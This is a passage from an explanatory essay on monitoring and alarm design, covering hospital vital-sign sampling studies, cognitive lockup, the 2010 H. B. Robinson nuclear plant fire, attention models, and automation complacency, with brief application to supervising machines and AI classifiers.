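The 96% figure is based on only about 22 patients. The hidden monitor was also an imperfect reference, since routine checks found low pressure in 34 patients when the monitor did not. The *PeriOperative Quality Initiative (POQI) international consensus statement on perioperative arterial pressure management* concludes that checks every four hours "nearly always" miss abnormal blood pressure and oxygen levels on the ward. This conclusion fits the oxygen results but is too strong for low blood pressure, since routine checks identified about half the affected patients.

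While patients were under anaesthesia, the anaesthetists missed few events and detected the rest a median of 1.2 minutes late. With a two-minute interval between readings, the median delay was 1.0 minute, which is half the interval, as expected with regular sampling. With a five-minute interval it was 1.4 minutes, less than the expected 2.5. Anaesthetists tend to choose the longer interval for stable patients, so we can't tell from comparing these groups how taking fewer readings would affect the delay for the same patient. The missed events were mild, with a median lowest pressure of about 60 mmHg.

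Hourly readings fall between these two settings. In *Postoperative hypotension in patients recovering from noncardiac surgery*, Flick, Stemmler and colleagues (2026) used hidden hourly cuff readings and found at least one pressure below 65 mmHg in 37.7% of 1,002 patients. They contrast this with 22% in an earlier analysis of routine spot checks, though that analysis covered different patients and a shorter period. The durations are less certain than the counts because they treated each reading as valid until the next, so a single low reading became an hour of low pressure.

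### When a thinned record exaggerates

Other errors are possible besides missing violations. In *Accuracy of Quantifying Hypotension During Surgery Using Physiological Sensor Data*, Jacobsson, Valadkhani and colleagues (2026) took beat-by-beat blood pressure records from 419 operations and thinned them to see what a coarser log would have shown. This is a cleaner test than comparing two instruments, because every version comes from the same measurements. They counted an event whenever the pressure stayed below 65 mmHg for at least a minute.

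Taking one reading every 15 seconds overstated the number of events by 27% and their total duration by 30%, mainly because separate dips were merged. If the pressure dips for 40 seconds, recovers for 10 and dips again for 40, neither dip lasts long enough to count. But if no reading falls within the recovery, the two look like one long event. The counting rule also contributes to the overcount, since four consecutive low readings count as a minute although only 45 seconds separate the first from the last.

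Storing the mean or median of each interval usually didn't help. Dividing every patient's total by a fixed correction factor removed the average error across the group, but individual figures were still unreliable because the right correction depends on how often a patient's pressure dips. The most robust measure was the area below the limit, which combines depth and duration and was only 11% too high. Short dips tend to be shallow, so wrongly including them adds little area. If a machine's limit has a minimum duration, the log should therefore store depth as well as time, or keep readings close enough together to show brief recoveries.

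### Applying the results to machines

The arithmetic of sampling and averaging is the same for a pump as for a patient, but percentages measured on patients can't be assumed to apply to pumps. A 90% loss reflects how long low-oxygen episodes last, how often nurses visit and perhaps what happens during those visits. Someone who supervises a machine has to measure the loss directly, by recording at short intervals for a trial period and then calculating what the planned log would have missed.

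Reading a thermometer on a pipe rarely changes the temperature, so individual readings from a machine should be more representative than those from a sleeping patient, whom a check can wake. The exception is when an operator corrects the process just before recording the value. The log should then include the reading that prompted the correction.

In software, a forbidden deletion can take milliseconds and has no meaningful average, a problem the hospital studies don't cover. An hourly count of 400 file operations doesn't show that one was a forbidden deletion, just as the mean of 99.2 doesn't show the peak at 112. The log therefore needs a separate entry for every action of a type that a limit covers.

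### The case against recording everything

Storage is the weakest objection to recording a few slowly changing quantities. Even a blood pressure waveform with 125 readings a second, at two bytes each, takes only about 22 megabytes a day. Jacobsson and colleagues suggest recording one value per heartbeat as a compromise, which takes about a hundredth of that space. But they list the volume of data across a whole hospital and the lack of efficient ways to handle it as barriers. Detailed records from thousands of machines could pose the same difficulty.

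Alarms are a more serious problem. Suppose noise gives a harmless reading a 1 in 1,000 chance of crossing its limit. Hourly readings would then produce a false alarm about once every six weeks. Readings every minute would produce 1.4 a day, or nearly 29 a day across 20 such quantities, although some neighbouring crossings would merge into one alarm. *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* likewise found that alarm rates rose rapidly when software scored patients' data over shorter periods.

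The load in real hospitals can be much heavier. *Patient Monitoring Alarms in an Intensive Care Unit* counted an average of 152.5 alarms per bed per day, or about one every nine minutes. Many alarms concern the equipment rather than the patient. In *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, detached heart-monitor leads and oxygen probes caused 44% of all alarms.

That last study suggests that requiring a violation to persist before the alarm sounds may reduce the load better than moving the limits. But a two-minute delay suppresses the alarm for every excursion shorter than two minutes, real or false. *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization* used a large patient database to simulate limits and delays that keep alarm rates low, but did not check whether the suppressed alarms had mattered. It is therefore safer to delay only the alarm and keep the underlying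 record complete, so that somebody can later examine what the delay suppressed.

A complete record is of little use to a supervisor who has to read it line by line, because twenty quantities recorded every minute produce 28,800 readings a day. The routine display should show only gaps, changes of instrument, and periods in which a maximum, minimum or rolling change crossed its limit, while the full series can stay in storage.

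### Detecting in time or reconstructing later

A log supports timely detection only if someone able to act learns of a violation before harm occurs. If people consult it only after an incident, even a detailed log can only help them reconstruct what happened. The hidden monitors in these hospital studies produced this kind of log, recording hours of low oxygen that nobody on the ward could see.

Khanna, O'Connell and colleagues (2026) compared continuous and intermittent monitoring in a randomised trial, reported in *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring*. All patients on two wards wore the same type of monitor, which took readings every 15 seconds. Staff on one ward could see the readings and received alerts when a patient crossed a limit, while staff on the other had only their usual four-hourly checks and alerts for extreme values. The wards swapped about every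 four weeks. In the 798 patients analysed, the median time with oxygen saturation below 90% was 70.8 minutes per 48 hours when staff could see the readings and 103.5 minutes when they could not.

The trial found no significant reduction in low blood pressure or fast heart rate, though low pressure was too rare to leave much room for improvement. It also couldn't establish what the nurses did differently, because they documented their responses poorly and about the same share of patients received oxygen in both groups. The researchers couldn't assess whether staff became tired of the alarms. *From perception to response* (Dong and Yang, 2026), a review of 32 studies of wearable hospital monitors, similarly found stronger evidence that monitors detect abnormalities than that staff respond in ways that help patients.

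The delay before a reading is entered also matters. *Man vs machine in emergency medicine* found that manual readings took an average of 7.7 minutes to reach the electronic record, against 0.6 minutes for automatic ones. The manual entries were almost as accurate, with 95% correct against 98%. For someone who relies on the record from another room, this lag adds to the detection delay, so the safety condition should include it along with the sampling interval. If harm follows 20 minutes after a violation starts, and recognising and correcting the violation takes 10, a lag of 7.7 minutes leaves at most 2.3 minutes between readings.

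For detection, the log should show the latest value beside its limit, the age of that value and the result of comparing the two. It should also alert a named person if the value is outside its limit or the comparison doesn't take place. For reconstruction, the log should keep the original readings with their times, the instrument that produced each one, the limit in force and every gap. One set of readings can serve both purposes if the software checks each reading against its limit on arrival and then keeps it.

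## Keeping attention from settling on one task

Reading an instrument takes about 0.4 seconds, according to the estimate behind Senders's dial experiments. A supervisor who goes half an hour without checking a critical gauge has therefore usually had time to look, but was probably absorbed in another task. A better log or a shorter official interval between checks won't help much if that happens.

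### One fault at a time

*Developing a Model of Cognitive Lockup for User Interface Engineering* (Mioch, Looije and Neerincx, 2010) describes the 1989 experiment from which the term "cognitive lockup" comes. Moray and Rotenberg asked people to supervise a simulated thermal-hydraulic plant (one in which flowing water carries heat) with four subsystems. One scenario had a single fault, while another had a second fault that began in a different subsystem before anyone could have dealt with the first. The faults had to overlap because people who can deal with one fault before the next begins lose nothing by handling them one at a time.

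Moray and Rotenberg tracked eye movements as well as control actions, since a person can look at a fault without doing anything about it. Participants took much longer to turn their attention to the second fault than to the first. In a real plant, the second fault would have continued to develop in the meantime.

Settling on one task lengthens the sampling interval for the others. If a supervisor is supposed to scan every 5 minutes but works on one repair for 25 minutes without looking up, the interval for everything else is 25 minutes. The safety condition then has to hold for the length of the longest repair rather than for the scheduled interval.

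Moray and Rotenberg attributed the delay to people's limited capacity to process information. Later experiments make that explanation less convincing. Kerstholt and colleagues (1996) also used four subsystems, but let participants stabilise a faulty one and return to it later. Most ignored this option and still handled the faults one after another. They may not have understood how quickly a neglected fault would grow.

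Meij (2004), in *Sticking to plans*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam, tested the capacity explanation more directly. Participants watched for fires on a simulated ship and had to work out each fire's priority and treatment. Two fires could burn at once. According to Mioch and colleagues, making the diagnosis harder did not change when participants detected the second fire. They noticed this fire but put out the first before attending to it, and were more likely to do so when they had already put effort into the first.

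A later firefighting experiment by Schreuder and Mioch supports this. *Failure to switch tasks due to cognitive lockup in airline pilots* (Singh, 2025) reports that participants who had nearly finished with an ordinary fire were much more likely to finish it before turning to an urgent one. Time pressure alone had no significant effect, according to the review's two fuller accounts of the experiment, though another passage reports the opposite. The tendency to finish the ordinary fire first weakened on later attempts as participants learned to prioritize urgent fires, so practice probably helps.

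Overload can also make people switch tasks too often. Grootjen, Neerincx and Veltman (2006) gave people several emergencies on a ship and found no lockup. The most heavily loaded participants switched between tasks far more often than the best strategy required. A supervisor who does this also needs help, but telling them to switch more often would make things worse.

The best-known accident in this literature is the crash of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 in 1972. The crew broke off a landing because of a problem with the landing gear, engaged the autopilot and worked on the problem. They missed an alarm and a message from air traffic control about their falling altitude. Singh notes that this may be a case of distraction rather than lockup, because the crew seem never to have detected the descent. The difference affects the remedy. A more noticeable warning might have helped this crew, but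 Meij's participants had already noticed the second fire and needed a rule about which fire to deal with first.

### Why people switch late

Mioch and colleagues built a model of lockup for testing cockpit designs. Each goal has a priority, which rises the longer the person neglects it. The person switches only when the neglected goal's priority exceeds that of the current goal by more than a switching cost, C:

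priority of neglected goal > priority of current goal + C

Suppose the current task has a constant priority of 5 and C is 2. A neglected task's priority starts at 4 and rises by 0.5 a minute. It becomes the more important task after 2 minutes, but the person switches only after 6, when its priority reaches 7. The extra delay is C divided by the rate of increase, or 2/0.5 = 4 minutes. If the priority rises by only 0.1 a minute, the extra delay is 20 minutes. The model therefore predicts the longest delays for problems that worsen slowly, such as a tank that is gradually emptying.

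Singh describes a scenario from the same research project in which a pilot is watching a thunderstorm near the destination when an engine fails. The pilot recognises the failure but keeps watching the storm for a while before dealing with the engine. The scenario illustrates the model but is not evidence for it. The model also raises the switching cost when a task needs more than 75% of the time available for it, an assumption that the firefighting results don't support.

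### How a quiet gauge loses to a flashing light

A second model predicts where people look. Christopher Wickens and colleagues called it SEEV, after its four terms: salience, effort, expectancy and value. A common version gives each part of a display an attractiveness score:

A = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

S is how strongly the area stands out. EF is the effort of getting there from where the person is looking, for example by turning the head or opening another screen. EX is how often the person expects new information there, and V is how much that information matters. The lower-case letters are weights, which researchers set or fit to data. Dividing each score by the total is one simple way to turn the scores into shares of attention.

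Suppose a control panel has a coolant temperature gauge, which is critical but rarely moves and sits off to one side. Near the operator is a flashing light for a minor drain pump. With invented values between 0 and 1, and every weight set to 1, the model gives:

| | Temperature gauge | Drain pump light |
|---|---|---|
| Salience (S) | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Effort (EF) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Expectancy (EX) | 0.3 | 0.8 |
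| Value (V) | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Score, S − EF + EX + V | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Predicted share of looks | 36% | 64% |
| EX × V | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Share based on EX × V | 79% | 21% |

The gauge gets about a third of the looks although its information is ten times as valuable. The last two rows are for an ideal observer, who ignores salience and effort and multiplies how often something happens by how much it matters. The same reasoning is behind the cost formula for sampling intervals, where the loss from not looking depends on λ × k.

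The table also shows how a designer can shift attention toward the gauge without requiring the operator to try harder. If the light stops flashing once someone has acknowledged it, its salience falls to 0.2 and the two scores are equal. Moving the gauge next to the light reduces the gauge's effort to 0.1 and raises its share to 57%. If a marker on the gauge also flashes as the temperature nears its limit, the gauge's salience rises to 0.9 and its share to 68%.

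The model has predicted pilots' attention fairly well in tests. Wickens, Sebok and colleagues compared its predictions with how pilots divided their attention across a realistic simulation of an automated Boeing 747 cockpit. They found a correlation of 0.85, which means the model accounted for about 72% of the variation between areas of the display. Designers can also apply it before a panel exists. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009) describe its use in NASA software that simulates a human operator. But predicting how people normally scan a panel is easier than predicting whether someone will notice a rare fault in time.

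Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) addressed that harder problem with an extended model and data from 25 studies of how often people miss unexpected events. They focused especially on events that don't stand out and happen away from the centre of gaze. A brighter alarm is only a partial answer. Steelman, McCarley and Wickens point out in *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces* that the demands of the task and the rest of the display also affect whether people notice an alert. In the example, a flashing marker on the gauge would help much less if twenty other lights on the panel were flashing.

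### The fire at H. B. Robinson

On 28 March 2010, a crew at the H. B. Robinson nuclear plant in South Carolina missed several important changes at once. The NRC inspection team's report, *H. B. Robinson Steam Electric Plant* (2010), gives a detailed timeline.

At 18:52 an electrical cable failed and caught fire. The voltage dropped, one of the reactor coolant pumps slowed, and the reactor tripped (shut down automatically). The loss of power also opened some drain valves, which let steam flow to the condenser, and prevented operators from closing the upstream valves from the control room. The escaping steam drew heat from the reactor coolant. As the coolant cooled it shrank, so its pressure and its level in the pressuriser (the tank that controls pressure) fell.

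The coolant pumps' seals need constant cooling. Charging pumps can inject water into the seals, or a separate cooling-water circuit can cool the reactor water before it reaches them. The brief power interruption closed a valve in the cooling-water circuit. Meanwhile, the charging pumps were emptying their supply tank. The pumps should have switched automatically to a much larger tank when the level fell to 12.4 inches, but the transfer failed because workers had fitted a wrongly configured part in 2008.

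| Time | What happened in the plant | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 18:52 | Fire and reactor trip; seal-cooling valve closed | Began the emergency procedure |
| 18:58 | Pressuriser level fell below the gauge's range | Did not recognise the size of the fall |
| 19:00 | Low pressure started safety injection, the emergency supply of water to the reactor; the charging pumps' transfer failed | Restarted the emergency procedure, but did not notice the failed transfer |
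| 19:12 | Supply tank reading reached 2–3 inches | Did not switch tanks |
| 19:24 | First high-temperature alarm on a coolant pump bearing | Had not yet found the closed valve |
| 19:25 | An instrument circuit lost power, which closed the main steam valves and ended the cooldown | Had taken no action to stop the cooldown |
| 19:31 | Cooling water returned to the pumps | Found the closed valve after 39 minutes and reopened it |
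| 19:37 | Charging flow stopped because the supply tank was empty | Did not identify the cause |
| 19:46 | Supply tank still empty | Identified the failed transfer after 46 minutes |

The coolant temperature fell by more than the permitted 100°F in an hour, and the crew did not recognise this during the cooldown or afterwards. The power loss that ended the cooldown was an accident. The plant's investigators concluded that an operator had bumped and broken a breaker handle on the way to restart a battery charger, though they could not find the electrical cause.

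The seals kept at least one source of cooling throughout, but only because the crew reopened the valve six minutes before the charging flow stopped. Otherwise, the seals would have had no cooling for 16 minutes, from 19:37 until a charging pump restarted at 19:53. The NRC's analysts assumed that damage would begin after 20 minutes without cooling. Nobody outside the plant was harmed, and the analysts estimated the probability of core damage, given what had happened, at 4.2 in 100,000.

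### Where each person was looking

Five people were in the control room within two minutes of the fire, yet for most of the next half hour none of them was free to watch the whole plant:

| Person | Main task | Effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Control room supervisor and reactor operator | Emergency procedures | Noticed the cooldown but thought it was normal |
| Third licensed operator | Fire procedure, for about 30 minutes from 18:56 | Could not make independent checks of the panels |
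| Shift manager and shift technical adviser | Both reviewing how to classify the emergency | Lost track of coolant temperature and pressuriser level |

The third operator was following the plant's rules, which called for a licensed operator to carry out the fire procedure while the other two worked through the emergency procedures. The fire procedure involved many calls to coordinate firefighters on and off the site. In interviews, the supervisor and reactor operator both said they had missed having a third person to check the panels. The shift manager and technical adviser were less justified in reviewing the classification at the same time, because one of them could have watched the plant.

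The crew was also unusually stretched. The NRC's *Sample Selections for Reviewing Licensed Operator Examinations and Training* (2010) notes that the shift had the minimum permitted staff, several of them in unfamiliar roles. The supervisor normally worked as a reactor operator, the third operator normally worked as a supervisor, and the technical adviser had been on shift for about a month. An experienced operator who might have helped was leading the fire brigade.

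Divided attention explains only part of what happened. Two crew members had learned from a simulator exercise that losing a coolant pump leads to a cooldown and then to safety injection, so they thought both were normal. But the exercise began at 50% power, and the plant had been at full power, where safety injection is less likely. Simulator training had also led operators to expect the seal-cooling valve to stay open after a power interruption. Another operator with the same training might have accepted the same explanation, given the same readings.

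The crew's handling of the supply tank is a clearer case of failed attention. Its low-level alarm had gone off, and its gauge read 2–3 inches for more than half an hour before anyone worked out why. The crew did not consult the alarm's written instructions, which were to switch tanks by hand.

Later that evening, the crew made a mistake that the rush after the trip can't explain. At 22:34, more than three and a half hours after the first fault, they tried to reset a set of protective relays under a normal operating procedure that assumed undamaged equipment. They had still not completed a satisfactory review of the alarms, one of which showed that the fault behind the relays' operation had not cleared. The reset sent power back into damaged equipment and started a second fire. The NRC team concluded that a thorough walk along the control boards could have led the crew to the right procedures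 first.

### Keeping someone on watch

A control room can guard against this by giving one person the job of watching the critical quantities and nothing else. At Robinson, either the shift manager or the technical adviser could have done this, so no extra staff would have been needed. The watcher must be allowed to refuse other work, because someone who looks idle is likely to be given the next urgent job. On a long watch, someone else should take over about every half hour, because Mackworth's observers missed many more signals after the first half hour.

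The watcher needs a short written list with a limit beside each quantity. For the first hour at Robinson, the list could have included the fall in coolant temperature over the past 60 minutes, the pressuriser level, the supply tank level and the temperatures of the coolant pump bearings. The limits matter because two people had already seen the cooldown and judged it from memory. An entry that reads "more than 100°F in an hour" makes that mistake less likely than one that reads "check that the cooldown looks normal".

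The list should consist mainly of quantities such as temperature, not valve positions. Nobody at Robinson expected the seal-cooling valve to close, so they wouldn't have thought to list it. Rising bearing temperatures would show a loss of cooling whatever its cause, though usually later than the valve's position would. The valve had been closed for 32 minutes when the first bearing alarm came, and the crew found it seven minutes later.

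The scans should follow a timer, since someone absorbed in a repair is a poor judge of when to look up. The pressuriser level went off its gauge six minutes after the trip, and safety injection began two minutes after that. Scanning every 2 minutes would have allowed three scans before the injection, at 18:54, 18:56 and 18:58, while scanning every 5 minutes would have allowed only one. If each of the four items takes 5 seconds to read and compare, a scan takes 20 seconds, and scanning every 2 minutes uses about 17% of one person's time. A dedicated watcher can easily do that, but someone working through an emergency procedure would have to stop 30 times an hour.

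The evidence for timed scans is indirect. The lockup experiments show that people stay on a task too long, but they don't show that a timer prevents this, and a busy person can dismiss a timer as easily as an alarm. A scan should therefore count only when the watcher has compared every item with its limit and recorded the result.

The crew also needs a trigger for handing work over, agreed in advance. "Ask for help if you feel overloaded" is a weak trigger, because a person who is locked onto one problem may not feel overloaded at all. It is better to use events that somebody else can see:

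- the watcher misses a scan;
- one person has to run two procedures at once;
- two people are doing the same job while nobody is watching the plant.

A rough workload calculation can serve as another trigger. Mioch and colleagues divide the time that tasks require by the time available, and cite earlier work that sets the overload threshold at 70–80%. Someone with 9 minutes of work in the next 10 minutes is at 90% and should pass some of it on. This threshold concerns overload in general, so staying below it won't necessarily prevent lockup.

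Handing over work also depends on knowing who is free. The supervisor at Robinson did not know that an auxiliary operator outside the fire brigade was available for jobs around the plant. As a result, a battery charger that should have been restarted within 30 minutes was off for 39. The shift manager also did not use technical staff in another room who could have assessed the electrical damage before the reset. A visible list of people and their current tasks would address both problems if one person keeps it up to date.

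Finally, the crew should review every active alarm before moving from an emergency procedure to a normal one, and before restoring power to damaged equipment. Both are natural points to pause, and the second fire shows that a crew with plenty of time may still not check the alarms.

### When updates become the distraction

Stopping more often to share information, an obvious response to these failures, made things worse for the Robinson crew. The NRC team found that the shift manager allowed crew updates so often early in the event that they interrupted the emergency procedures and slowed the operators' progress through them. Despite the updates, the crew did not recognise the size of the cooldown.

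The time lost to updates is easy to underestimate because everyone loses it. Suppose an update takes 30 seconds and each person then needs 15 seconds to find their place again. An update every 3 minutes would use 45 of every 180 seconds, or a quarter of the whole crew's time. A 20-second scan every 2 minutes uses a sixth of one person's time and interrupts nobody else.

Scans and updates should therefore run on different schedules. The watcher can scan every 2 minutes but speak only when a quantity crosses its limit, is on course to cross it before the next scan, or can't be read. The message should be short and addressed to one person: "Supply tank 10 inches, should have switched at 12.4." That person should repeat it back and say what they will do, because a busy colleague can hear a warning and still finish the current task before acting on it.

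Updates for the whole crew can usually wait until the end of a procedure step. They are still useful because people working on separate problems may not know how those problems interact. The NRC did not say how many updates would have been acceptable, and the right number probably depends on how quickly the plant is changing. A supervisor can at least ask whether the last update changed what anyone was doing. If several in a row changed nothing, the crew should hold updates less often, without changing the scans.

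## Adding an automated second monitor

An automated monitor, such as a float switch in a tank or an AI classifier that checks another AI system's actions, seems useful to a busy supervisor because it keeps checking when the supervisor is absorbed in a repair or loses concentration after half an hour. Together, the person and the monitor should miss fewer violations than either would alone, but the improvement is often much smaller than their separate miss rates suggest, because people watch differently once they have a monitor.

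### When the backup becomes the main check

Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, counted 188 warnings and caution alerts on the Boeing 707 and 455 on the 747. Until shortly before then, designers had mostly added warnings for conditions involved in recent serious accidents. Designers meant each warning as a backup to the pilot, who was still supposed to watch the instruments.

Wiener and Curry pointed out that a warning system is itself a form of automation. An autopilot automates control and leaves the pilot to monitor the computer, whereas an alarm automates monitoring by having the computer monitor the pilot. They asked when operators come to treat alerts "as primary devices rather than as backup devices", and whether this is sound practice.

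Suppose a pilot has to level off at 10,000 feet, and an alert sounds if the aircraft goes 300 feet past that height. At first the pilot watches the altimeter and levels off without help. On a few busy flights the alert sounds first, and the pilot corrects the height without harm. After hundreds of flights, the pilot does other work during the climb and waits for the alert. There are still nominally two checks, but the alert now detects nearly all the deviations. This is called primary–backup inversion.

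This change can happen without anyone deciding on it, and it may not show up in the safety record. As long as the alert works, the aircraft levels off at about the right height whether or not the pilot is watching, so the difference appears only when the alert fails. Anyone evaluating such a system should therefore check what share of violations the person notices before the alert sounds. If that share has fallen towards zero, the alert has become the main monitor rather than a backup.

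Even so, an alarm that people rely on may be much better than no alarm. Wiener and Curry report a dramatic fall in the number of aircraft flown into the ground after the US Congress required ground proximity warnings in 1974. Pilots often complained about false alarms, but Wiener and Curry judged the system very favourably overall.

### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

People can depend on a monitor in two ways. Compliance means acting when the monitor gives a warning. Reliance means relaxing, or turning to other work, when it is silent. This distinction, which the engineer Joachim Meyer introduced in the early 2000s, is useful because false alarms and misses affect the two behaviours differently.

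False alarms mainly weaken compliance, since someone who has answered ten alarms and found nothing will be slower to answer the eleventh. Misses mainly weaken reliance, provided the person finds out about them. Someone who discovers a violation the monitor missed has a reason to check the instruments more often.

The two effects aren't fully separate. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley gave people a tracking task and an imperfect alarm. An alarm prone to misses seemed to affect only reliance, while one prone to false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. This makes sense because a false alarm is obvious and can damage confidence in the whole device, whereas a miss may go unnoticed.

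A monitor can give good grounds for reliance and poor grounds for compliance at the same time. Suppose a violation is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and the monitor catches 90% of violations but also gives a false alarm in 1% of harmless cases. Over 100,000 checks:

| | Violation | No violation | Share that are violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 999 | About 1 in 12 |
| No alarm | 10 | 98,901 | About 1 in 10,000 |

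Because eleven out of twelve alarms are false, the supervisor will understandably be tempted to ignore them. When the monitor is silent, the chance of a violation is about 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 1,000, which is a fair reason to relax. Together these habits are dangerous, because the supervisor relies on the monitor instead of looking and then ignores its alarms.

Wiener and Curry describe one accident that followed obeying an alarm and another that followed disregarding one. In 1976, a Texas International DC-9 was taking off from Denver at about 150 knots when a false stall warning sounded. The other instruments were normal, and both pilots had experienced false stall warnings on take-off before. They abandoned the take-off anyway, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. In 1978, an Allegheny Airlines crew approached Rochester, New York, too fast. The ground proximity warning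 sounded three times, and company procedures required the crew to respond, but the captain continued. The aircraft crossed the start of the runway 61 knots above its reference speed and ran off the far end.

It would be unfair to fault the Denver crew for obeying the warning, because they had only a moment to choose between a probable overrun and trying to fly an aircraft that might not be flyable. When an alarm leaves no time to check whether it is true, operators who comply risk acting on a false alarm, so designers should try to give the warning early enough for operators to check it.

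Designers can also program a monitor to suppress obvious false alarms and rank the remaining alarms. This should improve compliance, but Wiener and Curry worried that the logic would become too complicated for operators to check, which could make them rely on it too much.

Misses are harder for people to notice than false alarms. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 participants monitored several automated displays that were 70%, 85% or 95% reliable. They overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm draws attention to the display that shows it to be false, while a person can find a miss only by checking unprompted. People therefore see more evidence against complying with a monitor's alarms than against relying on its silence, and may come to trust that silence more than they should.

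### The complacency experiments

In the classic experiment on reliance, by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), volunteers did three tasks in a simplified flight simulation. They kept a marker on target with a joystick, managed the fuel in a set of tanks, and supervised an automatic system that was supposed to detect and correct engine malfunctions. When the system failed to correct a malfunction, the volunteer had to notice it on the gauge and correct it.

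The engine had 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block. The automation handled 14 of the 16 for one group, a reliability of 87.5%, and 9 for another, or about 56%. For the remaining participants, its reliability alternated between these two levels from block to block.

People detected about 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and about 82% when its reliability alternated. Average reliability can't explain the difference, because the alternating version's average fell between those of the two constant versions. People probably stayed suspicious when performance changed but learned what to expect when it was steady, even if it was poor.

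Parasuraman and colleagues then gave people the engine gauges as their only task. People detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the automation's reliability. So the failures were easy enough to see, but people missed them when other work competed for their attention. This supports giving someone the sole job of watching, as the crew at Robinson could have done. It also suggests that a trial in which testers only watch the monitor will make the arrangement look safer than it is.

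The experiment is less informative about real alarms that fail once a year. Its automation failed between two and seven times in ten minutes, so people had plenty of chances to learn that it was fallible. People might rely more on a monitor that has never visibly failed, but they would also have better reason to.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. The review connected complacency with automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. Automation bias produces errors of commission (acting on wrong advice) and errors of omission (failing to act because the aid gave no prompt), which correspond roughly to too much compliance and too much reliance, respectively. The review also concluded that automation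 bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

Later results are more mixed. The 2019 experiment confirmed that a heavy workload makes people worse at detecting automation failures. But detection hardly changed with reliability, and participants looked about equally at all three displays. This may be because each participant saw all three levels of reliability side by side, whereas each volunteer in 1993 dealt with one automated system. Merritt and colleagues' *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019) cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still did worse than people with no automation.

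The psychological explanations are less well supported than the basic finding. Griffiths and colleagues had found that people took nearly ten seconds longer to resume manual control for each one-point increase in their trust in the automation. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) found no such effect, although people who were more engaged in the task responded faster when the automation did more of the work. Another plausible explanation is that reliable automation lets the mind wander. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* tested this with 16 volunteers at ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, and found that mind wandering did not depend on reliability, but the sample was small enough to miss a modest effect. For now, recording how often people look is a better way to measure monitoring than a questionnaire about trust.

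### When checking less is correct

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that these experiments had not shown complacency. They argued that a missed signal doesn't prove that someone checked too seldom. A person with several things to watch can't look at all of them at once, so they will miss some signals even with the best possible schedule of checks. If one system is very reliable, checking it takes time from others that need it more, and if a system never failed, there would be no need to check it.

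In their view, complacency has to mean checking less often than the best possible schedule requires. Showing that someone was complacent therefore requires calculating that schedule and recording how often the person looked. Someone who looks more often than the schedule requires is making the opposite mistake, excessive scepticism. Someone who follows the schedule may still miss a violation without having done anything wrong. They also objected on moral grounds, in a line quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*: "To claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator". The real fault might be in the system's design.

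The cost formula for choosing how often to look shows how strong this argument is. In the earlier example, a look cost 1, an undetected violation cost 10 a minute, and violations occurred once every 6,000 minutes. The best interval between looks was about 35 minutes. Now add a monitor that catches 90% of violations immediately. Only one violation in 60,000 minutes is left for the person to find, and the best interval becomes:

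√(2 × 60,000/10) = √12,000, or about 110 minutes

With the second monitor in place, the supervisor should look less than a third as often. Violations that the monitor misses will go undetected for 55 minutes on average instead of 17. An investigator who studied one of them would find that the supervisor hadn't looked for an hour or more, but on these figures the supervisor was right to look less often. The expected loss from looks and undetected violations together falls by about two thirds, from 0.058 to 0.018 a minute.

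The calculation depends on knowing the monitor's reliability. If the monitor is also down 5% of the time without anyone knowing, it misses 14.5% of violations, and the best checking interval is 91 minutes. A supervisor can't justify a long interval with a new monitor whose reliability nobody has measured. If the person is supposed to be a real backup, the safety condition still limits the interval, however good the monitor is.

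The 1993 experiment doesn't meet Moray and Inagaki's standard, because it measured failure detection rather than how often people looked, and it had no optimal schedule for comparison. The 82% score shows that people could catch more failures than the constant-reliability groups did, but not that catching them was worth the attention it took from the other two tasks.

In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson modeled the best way to divide attention in a multi-task flight simulation and applied the model to data from earlier experiments. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the model recommended, but they became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson argue that growing complacency would have made people less efficient.

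Their model also implies that people should look equally often whatever the automation's reliability. The 2019 experiment recorded eye movements, which is half of what Moray and Inagaki asked for. Its participants looked about equally at each display, which may have been right by Bagheri and Jamieson's rule. The square-root formula instead implies that, if the displays differ only in how often their automation fails, the one that fails 30% of the time should get √(30/5), or about 2.4, times as many looks as the one that fails 5% of the time. Whether these participants were complacent therefore depends on the standard, and settling the question requires first agreeing on the costs and on what the participants could have known about each display.

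A third approach measures whether people look at everything they need to verify advice. *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) tested 24 participants who ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. It compared the information they consulted with what they needed to confirm each diagnosis. Participants checked too little, and those who checked least were more likely to follow a false diagnosis. Exposing people to a few failures of the aid during training made them check more, which is more encouraging than the 2010 review's conclusion about training. The experiment has an explicit standard for checking, and it is probably the best evidence that people check too little. Its weakness is that complete verification isn't necessarily optimal when every check takes time.

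Accident investigators seldom have such a standard. Aerossurance describes a review by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch that classified "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75% of incidents involving track workers. In one near miss, at Bessacarr in 2015, a team walked back along a line without stopping the trains because they had done so safely earlier that day. Calling the team complacent is defensible, because one safe walk is very weak evidence of safety. Even if the chance of an incident were 95%, one walk in twenty would be uneventful. But the useful criticism is that the team had too little evidence to relax, which an investigator can say without calling anyone complacent.

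### What the person and the monitor miss together

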